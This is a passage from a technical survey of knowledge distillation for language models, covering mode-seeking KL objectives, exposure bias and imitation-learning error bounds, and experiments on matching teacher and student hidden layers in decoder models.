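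But in the two-city example, reverse KL favors a single city because of the ignored effect. Suppose that the teacher produces wrong pairs 1% of the time, so that every loss is finite, and that training ignores the effect of the first word on the second. The divergence on the first word alone is lowest when the student produces "New" half the time, as the teacher does. The second word then follows "New" and "Los" equally often, so its loss is lowest when the student produces "York" half the time. The student ends up with the same four equally likely pairs as with forward KL. The full gradient would have pushed the first word toward one city, because the student can't fit its second word to both.

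Reverse KL, as most developers implement it, is mode-seeking within each next-token distribution, but not necessarily across a whole answer. Gu and colleagues kept a version of the full gradient in MiniLLM, so their theoretical argument applies better to MiniLLM than to simpler methods that use the same divergence.

The simulated students also start from random weights or an arbitrary distribution, whereas Gu and colleagues started with a pretrained student and fine-tuned it on human-written responses before distillation. Such a student may already be close to the teacher on most tokens, where the direction of the KL hardly matters, and far from it on a few. All of these models also use probability under the teacher, or under a designated true distribution, as the measure of quality. A real teacher can assign high probability to a wrong answer and less to the correct one, and a mode-seeking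 student will then learn the wrong answer and drop the correct one.

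## Theory and measurement of errors that build up along a generated text

A classifier's answers don't affect its later inputs, so its average loss on a representative test set is a good guide to its performance in use. A text generator's output becomes part of its later input, so a student can have a low loss on prefixes that people or the teacher wrote and still predict badly on prefixes that only it would write.

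Robotics researchers encountered this problem earlier. A program that learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver gets no examples of how to return from the edge of the road, because the driver stayed in the middle. Learning from demonstrations is called imitation learning, and training only on recorded demonstrations is called behavior cloning. SeqKD is behavior cloning with the teacher as the expert, the prefix as the state and the next token as the action.

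### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved a bound on the total penalty a learner can incur by imitating an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with average probability e per step, measured on states the expert visits.

Until its first deviation, the learner sees the same states as the expert, so e correctly measures its error rate. The probability of deviating at least once in T steps is therefore at most T × e. After that, the learner may be in states it never trained on, where its error rate can exceed e. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, making up to T errors. The expected number of extra errors is therefore at most T × e multiplied by T, or e × T².

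For example, if e is 0.1% and T is 100, a learner that was always given the correct prefix would make 0.1 mistakes on average. If it instead got every step wrong from its first mistake onward, it would average 4.9. With T at 200, it would average 18.8, almost four times as many. The growth slows for long texts, since a learner can't make more than T mistakes.

If a student has a 1% chance of deviating from the expert at each token, it matches the expert throughout a 5-token answer 95% of the time, but throughout a 500-token answer only 0.7% of the time. That 0.7% is the chance of reproducing one particular answer, which few users need. Most prompts have many good answers, so a deviation may not be a mistake, and even a real mistake may not ruin the rest of the text if the student can continue sensibly.

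### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would take. The trainer adds these examples to the dataset, retrains the learner on all of it and repeats the process, then keeps the version that does best in validation.

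Their bound replaces e × T² with u × T × e, where e is the learner's error rate on its own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after. The proof uses runs in which the learner takes the first few steps and the expert takes the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes a single action. That action is wrong with average probability e, and if it is wrong, it adds at most u to the total cost. Going from a run entirely by the expert to one entirely by the learner takes T such changes.

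If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small and the bound grows in proportion to length. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. A clumsy word in an essay is probably recoverable, but a wrong assumption in a proof may not be.

DAgger also needs an expert that can label any state and a number of training rounds roughly proportional to u × T. A single learner must do well on the states from all the rounds together. Its error rate on these states may be higher than on the expert's states, especially for a small student that must learn to continue both good and bad prefixes.

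Labels from a human expert are expensive, but a teacher model can supply its probabilities for any prefix. Agarwal and colleagues proposed on-policy distillation, which applies the same idea to language models.

### When the expert's own text is enough

The quadratic bound takes e as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how large the error remains after a learner trains on n demonstrations. Their learner minimizes the log loss, as SFT and SeqKD do.

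For an expert that always makes the same choice in the same state, they considered the probability that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run. This probability is the same whether the learner or the expert acts, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. If it is low on the expert's text, it is therefore equally low on the learner's. Longer demonstrations also expose more errors. A learner that disagreed with the expert at 1% of tokens would do so about five times in a 500-token demonstration.

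If R is the highest total reward for a run and the learner chooses among N possible models, then with probability 1 − δ its expected shortfall is at most

8R × log(2N / δ) / n

Length doesn't appear in this formula. For a math answer that is either right or wrong, R is 1 however long the solution is. If every token earns a separate reward, R and the shortfall both grow with length, but only linearly. Foster and colleagues also proved that querying the expert can't improve on this in general.

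The result assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly and that the set of possible models doesn't grow with length. A transformer roughly meets the second condition because it uses the same weights at every position. When the expert samples its answers, as real teachers do, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, but it still doesn't depend on length if R is fixed.

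In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the learner had the same architecture as the expert. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow noticeably as runs lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. It did grow with length on their only language task, in which small transformers had to close sequences of brackets in the correct order. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to longer sequences needing a more complex model, and they point out that the norms of the expert's weights also grew. This explanation is plausible, but weight norms are only indirect evidence for it.

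A distilled student is usually too small to represent its teacher exactly, but a low enough forward KL between their distributions over whole responses still limits how much more often the student fails. By Pinsker's inequality, a forward KL of 0.02 guarantees that no kind of failure is more than 10 percentage points more common in the student's responses than in the teacher's. This KL is a sum over tokens, however, so an average of 0.004 per token adds up to 2 in a 500-token response. The inequality's limit is then 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out.

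*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that can't represent the expert, and gives distillation into a weaker student as an example. It compares distributions over whole responses using squared Hellinger distance, which is bounded, unlike KL. By this measure, next-token training can produce a student that is farther from the teacher than the best available student by a factor proportional to response length. In the worst case, every loss that sums separate terms for each token has this problem, including the losses used in on-policy methods. Another procedure avoids it but requires too much computation to be practical. These results support the worry about small students, but they don't show that on-policy distillation will solve the problem.

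On-policy training may help for other reasons. Foster and colleagues built a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to learn, but the second action can easily correct a poor first action. A learner that has only demonstrations must copy the first action, while one that can query the expert can learn the correction instead. By analogy, a student that can't reproduce its teacher's opening sentences might still learn to continue well from its own.

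In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a teacher that occasionally makes random errors and a student meant to match how well the teacher would do without those errors. Even if each token has only a 1% chance of a random error, almost every 500-token text from the teacher contains at least one. They proved that the number of texts needed for behavior cloning can grow exponentially with text length, but grows only polynomially if the teacher is queried on the student's own text.

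They tested this on sums of 31 numbers and on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems. Their on-policy method did much better than behavior cloning and standard on-policy distillation when the teacher was noisy, and about as well when it was not. For GSM8K, however, the noisy teacher used a sampling temperature of 4, which makes output far more random than a developer would normally choose.

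### Whether language models recover

The worst case assumes that a model never recovers from an odd prefix. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption on models trained on Wikipedia text. The models continued real text, their own text, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. Continuations of real text and of the models' own text looked about equally good. Even after shuffled text, the models soon wrote fairly good text, an ability He and colleagues call self-recovery.

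To measure the effect, they computed how far the model's next-word distribution diverged from the true one, then divided the average divergence after the model's own prefixes by the average after real prefixes. A ratio of 1 means that the model's predictions are, on average, no worse after its own prefixes than after real ones. The true distribution of Wikipedia text is unknown, so they used a 16-layer transformer in its place and trained a 4-layer transformer on text sampled from the larger model. This is essentially SeqKD with sampling. The student had a perplexity of 84 on real text, far worse than the teacher's 24.

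| Student's prefix | Ratio, 20 words | Ratio, 40 words | Ratio, 60 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own text | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 |
| Shuffled text | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 |

The student's own text therefore made its predictions only 1–2% worse, and this gap did not grow over these lengths. Prefixes of 80 and 100 words gave similar results. Human raters scored text from the 16-layer model out of 5, and rated continuations of real text at most 0.04 points higher for quality and 0.13 points higher for consistency with the context.

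He and colleagues also give a reason to expect exposure bias to have small effects. It would be severe if a model often wrote the prefixes it handles worst. The model usually handles those prefixes badly because they are rare in the training text, and training on that text also teaches it to write them rarely.

But the ratio measures only whether the source of the prefix matters. A model that made no use of its prefix would score a perfect 1, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Early errors also do less harm in Wikipedia-style text, where a wrong date rarely makes the next sentence harder to write. In a calculation, by contrast, a wrong number can lead to a wrong answer even if the model predicts every later token well.

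### Excess accumulated error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with a related measure, ExAccErr (excess accumulated error). With p for the teacher and q for the student, the error over the first l tokens of the student's own text is

R(l) = E over y from q of Σₜ KL(p(· | cₜ) || q(· | cₜ))

B(l) is the same sum with prefixes from the teacher, and

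ExAccErr(l) = 100% × (R(l) − B(l)) / B(l)

To compute ExAccErr, a researcher has each model continue the same prompts, then runs both models over all the resulting prefixes. If the forward KL averages 0.10 per token on the teacher's text and 0.14 on the student's, then over 100 tokens B is 10, R is 14 and ExAccErr is 40%.

Arora and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as the student. In place of a teacher, they used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The models continued 20,000 passages, each 50 tokens long, up to a length of 512. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length, and ExAccErr almost linearly. Its size depended heavily on the decoding method:

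| Decoding | ExAccErr | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling, T = 1.2 | 25% | 16% |

People repeated only 3% of such sequences. Arora and colleagues infer that accumulated error causes much of the repetition, since the student is the same in every row. But the correlation would also appear if greedy decoding produced repetition for other reasons and the repeated text then raised the error.

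They also found that perplexity on supplied text correlated almost perfectly with the error on the teacher's prefixes (0.9997) but only weakly with the error per token on the student's own prefixes (0.40). The first correlation follows almost by definition. The second supports their warning about test loss, but it compares different lengths of text from one student, so it doesn't show that perplexity ranks students wrongly.

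Even with sampling at a temperature of 1, their 39% is far above the 1–2% that He and colleagues found. The 39% comes from much longer texts and is based on KL, which has no upper limit, so a few very bad prefixes can dominate the average. He and colleagues used divergences with a maximum. The small GPT-2 had also not been trained on its teacher's text or on the Wikipedia articles, so the lack of fine-tuning may explain part of the gap.

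ExAccErr measures disagreement with the teacher, although *DistillLens* (2026) describes it as isolating the loss of performance that the student's own text causes. A harmless difference in wording can count against the student, and the metric's usefulness depends on the teacher's predictions being sensible on odd prefixes. ExAccErr is also relative, so it can rise even when the student improves. If training lowered the KL in the example above from 0.10 to 0.05 on the teacher's text and from 0.14 to 0.10 on the student's, ExAccErr would rise from 40% to 100%. It should therefore appear alongside R, B and a direct measure of quality.

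### Measurements on recent models

Gu and colleagues adapted ExAccErr to compare distillation methods in MiniLLM, and others have since applied it to newer students. Based on 1,000 examples, *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports signs of persistent exposure bias in students that process both images and text.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) examined a 4-billion-parameter student from Alibaba's Qwen3 family trained on text from much larger teachers. As the text got longer, the student's next-token distributions on its own text moved further from its distributions on the teacher's text, and the paper interprets this as accumulating error. The teacher's distributions on the two kinds of text also moved further apart. Some of this drift would occur without any errors, because two good solutions to the same problem can have different next words.

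Problems with a correct final answer avoid that ambiguity. *O$^2$PD* (2026) repeated the prefix-switching experiment on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the student and a 4-billion-parameter one as the teacher. Alone, the student solved 73.8% of the problems and the teacher solved 85.8%. The student's accuracy rose as it continued from longer portions of the teacher's solutions, while the teacher's accuracy fell as it continued from longer portions of the student's solutions. In DAgger's terms, u is not small here, because even the teacher often can't recover from the student's mistakes. The student's gain is weaker evidence of exposure bias, since a longer portion of the teacher's solution also leaves less of the problem to solve.

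Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, found that even a short opening written by the teacher can help the student considerably. In *O$^2$PD*, the most likely tokens of teacher and student overlapped least near the start of the student's solutions, even after training that targeted the first 20%. If errors accumulated steadily, the mismatch would be largest near the end. These results suggest that, at least in math, much of the damage comes from choosing a poor approach early on, after which the teacher and student may agree on almost every token of a wrong solution.

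## Experiments that apply hidden-layer matching to decoder models

For BERT, matching the teacher's hidden layers worked better than matching its outputs alone. The same losses can be applied to a decoder, because it also computes a hidden state for every token at every layer. Researchers disagree about how much they help. Some report needing a thousandth of the usual training text, while others find almost no gain over matching logits.

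### How matching works in a decoder

A decoder keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this vector, and the output layer turns the final vector into logits. Hidden-layer matching pairs a student layer with a teacher layer, runs both models on the same text and penalizes the distance between the two layers' vectors at every token.

The teacher's and student's hidden vectors usually differ in width. In *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) used a teacher with vectors of 2,560 numbers and a student with vectors of 640. A small learned map f converts the student's vectors to the teacher's width and is discarded after training. If f is linear, its outputs span at most 640 of the teacher's 2,560 dimensions, so the student can't reproduce every possible teacher state.

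The vectors also differ in size, because the residual stream can grow from layer to layer and the teacher has more layers. At the middle layer, Guigon and colleagues measured a mean squared magnitude of about 300,000 in the teacher and 100,000 in a pretrained model with the student's design. They therefore divided each vector by its length before comparing them:

hidden loss = mean squared error between h_T / ‖h_T‖ and f(h_S) / ‖f(h_S)‖

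If the teacher's vector is (30, 40) and the student's is (3, 4), the squared differences add up to 2,025 before this step and to zero after it. The loss then depends only on the vectors' directions, as DistilBERT's cosine loss does.

Storing the teacher's outputs is a bigger obstacle than it was for BERT. Developers often run the teacher once, save its outputs and reuse them for many students. They can keep only the 128 or so largest logits for each token, but a hidden state has no similar set of negligible values to drop. At two bytes per number, one layer of this teacher takes up about 5 kilobytes per token, ten times as much as 128 logits with their token IDs. Saving one layer for 150 billion tokens would take almost 770 terabytes, and saving all 34 would take 26 petabytes. Guigon and colleagues saved only the middle layer.

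TinyBERT's attention maps are even harder to match, since they have an entry for every pair of tokens. Current models use FlashAttention, which is fast partly because it never writes the full map to memory, so matching the maps means giving it up. *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapted TinyBERT's method to the architecture of Meta's Llama models. The adapted method processed 65,000 tokens per second, compared with 146,000 for ordinary training on the same hardware. The paper's own method, which matches other activations, reached 84,000.

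### Students built from the teacher's layers

In most early tests, the student started with some of the teacher's layers. Hugging Face tried to repeat DistilBERT's success on a text generator with *DistilGPT2*, using the smallest GPT-2 as the teacher. It reported that DistilGPT2 had six layers and 82 million parameters, compared with 124 million for GPT-2, and ran twice as fast. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, DistilGPT2 had a perplexity of 21.1 and GPT-2 had 16.3, according to the model description that Microsoft hosts.

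That is a noticeable loss of quality, but it is little evidence about hidden-layer matching, because it is unclear whether DistilGPT2 was trained that way. According to its description, the training procedure was similar to DistilBERT's, which included a cosine loss on hidden states. But *Less is More* (Liang, Zuo and colleagues, 2022) describes DistilGPT2's objective as output matching plus the ordinary loss, with no hidden-state term.

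Shleifer and Rush (2020), in *Pre-trained Summarization Distillation*, ran a more informative test on models that summarize news articles or translate. These models have both an encoder and a decoder, but in most experiments they kept the teacher's whole encoder and shrank only the decoder. They made a three-layer decoder by copying the first, seventh and last of the teacher's twelve decoder layers. They then compared ordinary fine-tuning, matching the teacher's logits and hidden states, and SeqKD. In the matching runs, each student layer had to reproduce the work of four teacher layers.

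Summaries were scored with ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a reference summary, and translations with BLEU:

| Teacher and task | Teacher | Fine-tuning only | Logits and hidden states | SeqKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, XSum summaries | 22.3 | 21.1 | 21.6 | 21.4 |
| Pegasus, XSum summaries | 24.6 | 22.6 | 21.9 | 23.2 |
| BART, CNN summaries | 21.1 | 21.2 | 21.0 | 19.9 |
| Marian, English to Romanian | 27.7 | 25.9 | 25.0 | 26.9 |
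| mBART, English to Romanian | 26.5 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.1 |

Hidden-layer matching was the best method only for BART on XSum. Removing the hidden-state loss made the student worse in that setting but had a negligible effect elsewhere. Adding TinyBERT's attention loss slowed training without improving the results, and adding DistilBERT's cosine loss made no difference. Shleifer and Rush ran 102 of their 287 experiments on BART and XSum, more than on any other combination, and conceded that 60 more runs with Pegasus might have found improvements. Matching's success on BART and XSum may therefore be partly due to tuning.

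Copying the layers mattered more. On CNN, a student with copied decoder layers reached a validation loss of 2.02, compared with 3.91 for one whose decoder started from random weights. On XSum the gap was smaller (2.14 against 2.26).

Liang and colleagues built a six-layer student from the layers of GPT-2, a decoder-only model. They trained it on web text with output matching alone, then with an added loss on the hidden states of six paired layers. They suspected that a small student wastes capacity on copying details of the teacher's hidden states that are irrelevant to the next token. To remove these details, they kept the teacher fixed and trained a linear filter on each chosen teacher layer to predict the next token from that layer's hidden state. The student then had to match only the filtered states.

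| Model | Perplexity, web text | Perplexity, Wikipedia | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (teacher) | 23.1 | 37.5 | 46.0% |
| Output matching | 29.1 | 49.0 | 22.9% |
| Output and plain hidden-layer matching | 29.7 | 51.9 | 22.0% |
| Output and filtered matching | 28.5 | 48.1 | 23.0% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel. Plain matching made the student worse on all three measures, and filtering improved it slightly. On the web text, where lower scores are better, the released DistilGPT2 scored 31.9 and Liang and colleagues' own version of the same recipe scored 29.1, so retraining the baseline improved the score by 2.8 points. Filtering improved it by 0.6.

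### Pruned models with billions of parameters

Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) tested hidden-state losses on much larger models in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*. They removed the least important parts of the 15-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4, then distilled the original into what was left to produce the Minitron models.

In one version they removed 16 of the 32 layers and retrained the rest on 1.8 billion tokens. They measured the loss on held-out text:

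| Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Logits only | 2.155 |
| Logits and third-to-last layers | 2.145 |
| The same, plus word embeddings | 2.141 |
| Logits, last layers and word embeddings | 2.180 |
| Logits, student's last layer to teacher's middle layer, and word embeddings | 2.240 |

The best combination improved the loss by 0.014, and a bad choice of layers made it worse by 0.085. According to the team, matching the last layers worked poorly because the final one or two layers of a language model are highly specialized. Matching several layers at once either did not help or did harm. A version of MiniLM's loss on attention relations did not help the student either.

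In another version, the team kept all the layers but made them narrower. After 18.9 billion tokens, the student trained with hidden-state losses scored 58.0 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 58.3 for the student trained on logits alone. The differences on two other benchmarks were about as small. Muralidharan and colleagues therefore recommend hidden-state losses only when pruning removes many layers. NVIDIA's follow-up, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a paper on a Polish model, both use logits alone.

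A randomly initialized 8-billion-parameter model reached a validation loss of 3.953 on the same 1.8 billion tokens. Inheriting half the teacher's layers therefore lowered the loss by about 1.8, more than a hundred times the gain from the best hidden-state loss. Longer training would shrink that gap, since 1.8 billion tokens is very little for a model trained from scratch.

The team also compared ways of matching the logits. For the model with 16 layers, forward KL gave a validation loss of 2.155 and reverse KL gave 2.665. On an older model the losses were much closer, at 2.117 for forward KL, 2.134 for cosine distance, 2.140 for reverse KL and 2.144 for squared error. Dropping the ordinary label loss improved the forward-KL result to 2.107. A temperature of 1 worked best among the four they tried, and keeping 100 or fewer of the teacher's logits caused a significant drop in accuracy. However,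 validation loss favors forward KL because both increase when a model gives low probability to text that occurs, and it doesn't show which student would write better answers.

### A pretraining test with equal compute

Guigon and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, removed the advantage of inherited weights by starting their students from random weights. Their teacher was a version of Gemma 3 with 3.4 billion parameters, trained on 106 billion tokens of C4, a collection of English web pages. The students had 123 million and 735 million parameters and trained on up to 108 billion and 168 billion tokens, respectively.

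The experiments tested hidden-layer matching in two forms. The joint version adds a hidden-layer loss to the usual mixture of label loss and logit matching throughout training. The two-phase version follows FitNets, a 2015 method for image classifiers. It first trains the lower half of the student to match the teacher's middle layer, then switches to ordinary logit matching for the rest of the run. The first phase used 1% to 5% of the computing budget.

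All methods used the same total number of arithmetic operations. For the smaller student, the joint version needs 2.7% more operations per token than logit matching, so it trained on slightly less text. The first phase of the two-phase version needs only 44% of the usual operations per token, because training skips the upper layers and the output layer.

The researchers did not count the teacher's computation because they had saved its outputs for reuse. This keeps the comparison between the two kinds of distillation fair, but it favors both over training without a teacher. For a single 735-million-parameter student, running the teacher would take about one and a half times as much computation as training the student.

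They tried three learning rates, two temperatures and two label weights for each distillation method. The table gives the results for each method's best settings. Log-perplexity is the average negative log probability per token, and lower is better in every column.

| Method | 123M student, C4 log-perplexity | 735M student, C4 log-perplexity | 735M, HellaSwag errors | 735M, ARC-Easy errors | 735M, LAMBADA errors |
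|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 3.063 | 2.639 | 44.0% | 41.6% | 44.5% |
| Logits | 3.005 | 2.609 | 42.8% | 40.2% | 42.3% |
| Logits and hidden layer, joint | 3.005 | 2.608 | 43.0% | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| Hidden layer, then logits | 3.000 | 2.607 | 42.6% | 40.9% | 42.8% |
| Teacher | 2.397 | 2.397 | 31.9% | 33.9% | 37.7% |

In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. For the larger student, logit matching closed 0.030 of the 0.242 gap between the student trained without a teacher and the teacher, and two-phase matching closed another 0.002. No method was consistently best across the benchmarks, which also included PIQA, WinoGrande and a set of Wikipedia articles.

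The gain on C4 was small but consistent. Across both student sizes, the two-phase version beat logit matching with the same settings in 44 of 48 comparisons, tied in three and lost one by 0.001. The comparisons are not independent, because each logit-matching run is the baseline for two others, and the budget did not allow repeating runs with different random seeds. Even so, a gain this consistent is probably not noise.

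The gain depended on the learning rate. For the larger student, two-phase matching improved log-perplexity by 0.013 to 0.023 at the lowest rate and by at most 0.002 at the highest. The baseline was also much worse at the lowest rate (2.730 at best, against 2.609). Testing only the lowest rate would have overstated the gain by a factor of about ten.

Guigon and colleagues suggest that the first phase gives the student a better starting point without changing what it can eventually learn. They offer several reasons why their results differ from those of the encoder studies. Earlier comparisons mostly matched the number of training tokens rather than the amount of computation, and researchers who introduce a new method seldom tune the baseline as carefully. Many earlier students also started with pretrained weights or learned one specific task, which gives the hidden states a clearer purpose.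 Finally, a method designed for small image classifiers may need a more thorough redesign for language models.

The benchmarks in these experiments scored the probabilities that the students assigned to supplied text, so the students never had to continue text they had generated. Hidden-layer matching on a fixed corpus also does not address exposure bias.

### Two studies with large gains

Hao and colleagues reached a far more favorable conclusion with a method called Low-Rank Clone. Each weight matrix of the student is the teacher's matrix multiplied by a smaller, trainable one:

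W_student = W_teacher × W_projection

Training changes only the projections and a few normalization parameters. The student's weights are therefore a compressed version of all the teacher's weights, and it has the same number of layers. Besides matching logits and predicting the next token, the student learns to match many of the teacher's internal activations, including those of the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately after the attention step. The same projections convert the teacher's outputs to the student's width, so the method needs no extra map.

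A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with Low-Rank Clone, using a teacher from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, averaged 65.0 on nine question-answering tests after 20 billion tokens. Alibaba's own Qwen3-1.7B averaged 63.2 after 36 trillion tokens, 1,800 times as many. Judging by the speeds above, Low-Rank Clone takes about 1.7 times as long per token as ordinary training, which reduces the difference in training time to a factor of about 1,000. This estimate leaves out the pretraining of the teacher, whose weights the student inherits.

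A comparison with Sheared Llama, a model pruned from Llama 2, is fairer because both students had the same teacher and training data. Low-Rank Clone averaged 52.7 after training on 10 billion tokens, and Sheared Llama averaged 52.5 after training on 50 billion. But Low-Rank Clone scored lower on five of the nine tests, by about nine points on two of them. It made up for this mainly on CommonsenseQA, where it scored 36.4% and Sheared Llama scored 18.9%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing.

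To measure the contribution of activation matching, Hao and colleagues trained a student with the same projections but no activation losses. It took more than twice as long as the complete method to reach a training loss of 3.0. That is a substantial benefit, although 3.0 is an early milestone, since the complete method reached 2.639 by the end of the 2.5-billion-token experiment. Removing the loss on the feed-forward "gate" activations raised the final loss to 2.677. Removing the loss on attention queries or keys lowered it slightly, to 2.630 and 2.629 respectively, so the parts that TinyBERT and MiniLM emphasized seem to matter least here.

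The team also found evidence that the student stores facts in the same places as its teacher. When they switched off the 50 feed-forward neurons most active in the teacher on factual questions, the teacher's score fell from 0.85 to 0.62. Switching off the student's neurons at the same indices lowered its score from 0.48 to 0.33, while switching off 50 random neurons made no difference. However, the inherited weights alone might produce this correspondence, since the projection preserves the order of the neurons.

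Dasgupta and Cohn (2025), in *Improving Language Model Distillation through Hidden State Matching*, found large gains without inherited weights. They compared the two models' hidden states using centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead of converting the student's vectors to the teacher's width with a learned linear map. For a batch of tokens, each model has a table of the dot products between every pair of its hidden states, after subtracting the mean. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, so the models can have different widths, as with MiniLM's value relations. The loss is 1 − √CKA.

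| Student and task | No hidden loss | Linear map | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 80M, CNN summaries (ROUGE-2) | 15.1 | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| BART, 239M, CNN summaries (ROUGE-2) | 19.0 | 19.2 | 19.5 |
| mBART, 122M, English to Romanian (BLEU) | 8.8 | 8.0 | 18.7 |
| mBART, 300M, English to Romanian (BLEU) | 23.6 | 24.6 | 26.3 |

The linear map hurt performance when the student was more than about three times smaller than the teacher, while CKA helped most in those cases. For students of Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, training with the linear map didn't converge, and CKA added 1.2 to 1.9 BLEU points. All these generators have encoders, so the study doesn't test a decoder-only model, but its results make it unlikely that hidden-layer matching fails merely because a model generates text.

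### Whether the choice of layers matters

If a student benefits because it learns to compute the same things in the same order as its teacher, pairing the layers wrongly should hurt its performance. Yu, Wen and Mou (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, using three-layer students and twelve-layer teachers. In the models used for generation, the encoder and decoder each had that many layers. They paired the layers in order, in reverse or in a shuffled order, or matched every student layer to the teacher's middle layer.

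| Pairing | MNLI accuracy, random start | MNLI, copied layers | Translation BLEU, random start | Translation, copied layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden loss | 63.2 | 77.4 | 8.0 | 22.4 |
| In order | 72.5 | 79.7 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| Reversed | 69.3 | 79.2 | 17.2 | 21.6 |
| Shuffled | 71.2 | 79.3 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| All to the middle layer | 74.0 | 79.4 | 17.2 | 21.9 |

Even pairing layers in reverse order gave most of the benefit. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that, from the student's hidden state, the states of different teacher layers lie in roughly the same direction, so matching any of them moves the student the same way. The exception was DART, a task of turning structured data into sentences, where all four pairings lowered the score of randomly initialized students from 38.8 to between 32.6 and 33.9, perhaps through overfitting. All four raised the DART score of students initialized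 with layers copied from the teacher.

The Minitron results limit how far this generalizes, because a bad pairing of layers was clearly worse than none in those experiments. The worst pairing trained the student's last layer, which feeds the output layer directly, to resemble a layer from the middle of the teacher. For models that process images and text, *CompoDistill* (2025) also describes the choice of layer pairing as critical when matching attention, and reports the best results from matching groups of layers.

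Another option is to compare the next-token probabilities that hidden states produce. *DistillLens* gets these probabilities with the logit lens, which passes an intermediate hidden state through the model's output layer, and trains the student to match the teacher's. This improved on reverse KL alone whether the matched layers were the first five, the last five before the output, or five spread across the model.

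### Inherited weights, compute and tuning

Inherited weights account for most of Low-Rank Clone's thousandfold saving, since its activation losses contributed a factor of about two early in training. But inheritance can't explain why matching seems to help in some studies and not in others. If anything, it reduces the benefit, because copied layers already contain much of what the student would learn from matching hidden states. In Yu and colleagues' translation experiment, matching layers in order added 10.1 BLEU points to a student with random weights and 0.3 to one with copied layers.

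Unequal compute explains little of the disagreement either. Joint matching increased compute by only 2.7% for Guigon and colleagues' smaller student. Bui and colleagues gave all methods the same training time and still found that hidden-layer matching helped encoders. Their result is consistent with a real difference between encoders and decoders.

Training length and baseline quality fit the results better. Dasgupta and Cohn's smallest mBART student and Guigon and colleagues' smallest student are almost the same size, at 122 and 123 million parameters, and both started from random weights. The first was pretrained on at most about 0.5 billion tokens, and the second on up to 108 billion. Without a hidden loss, the mBART student scored 8.8 BLEU, which suggests that it had barely learned to translate. Dasgupta and Cohn also used the same training settings for every method, and these may not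 have suited the baseline. Low-Rank Clone's early speedup and the larger gains at Guigon and colleagues' lowest learning rate also suggest that matching hidden states helps a student learn faster at first, but that a well-tuned baseline catches up when training is long enough.

These studies differ in too many other ways to be certain of that, and Dasgupta and Cohn's results also suggest an objection to the negative finding. Guigon and colleagues used a linear map in the joint version and a small neural network in the two-phase version. Their students were 4.5 and 27 times smaller than the teacher, well beyond the point at which a linear map stopped working for BART and mBART. A CKA loss might do better. Using it to train a randomly initialized decoder-only student on 100 billion tokens, and comparing the result with a tuned baseline, would show whether its advantage lasts.

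## Head-to-head comparisons on instruction following

The claim that classifier methods transfer poorly is mainly about models that follow instructions. In the hidden-layer experiments, however, researchers mostly scored decoder students on existing text, so few of the students had to answer a prompt. In MiniLLM, Gu and colleagues trained the same students with SFT, supervised KD, SeqKD and their own method, then compared the answers. Agarwal and colleagues ran a similar comparison at about the same time, with different models and a wider range of losses.

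### What the standard methods added to SFT

Gu and colleagues used databricks-dolly-15k, which contains 15,000 instructions with human-written responses. After they removed overlong examples and held out 1,500 for validation and testing, about 12,500 remained for training. The teachers were a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and two 13-billion-parameter models from Meta's OPT and LLaMA families, all fine-tuned on the same data. The students came from the same families and had between 120 million and 7 billion parameters.

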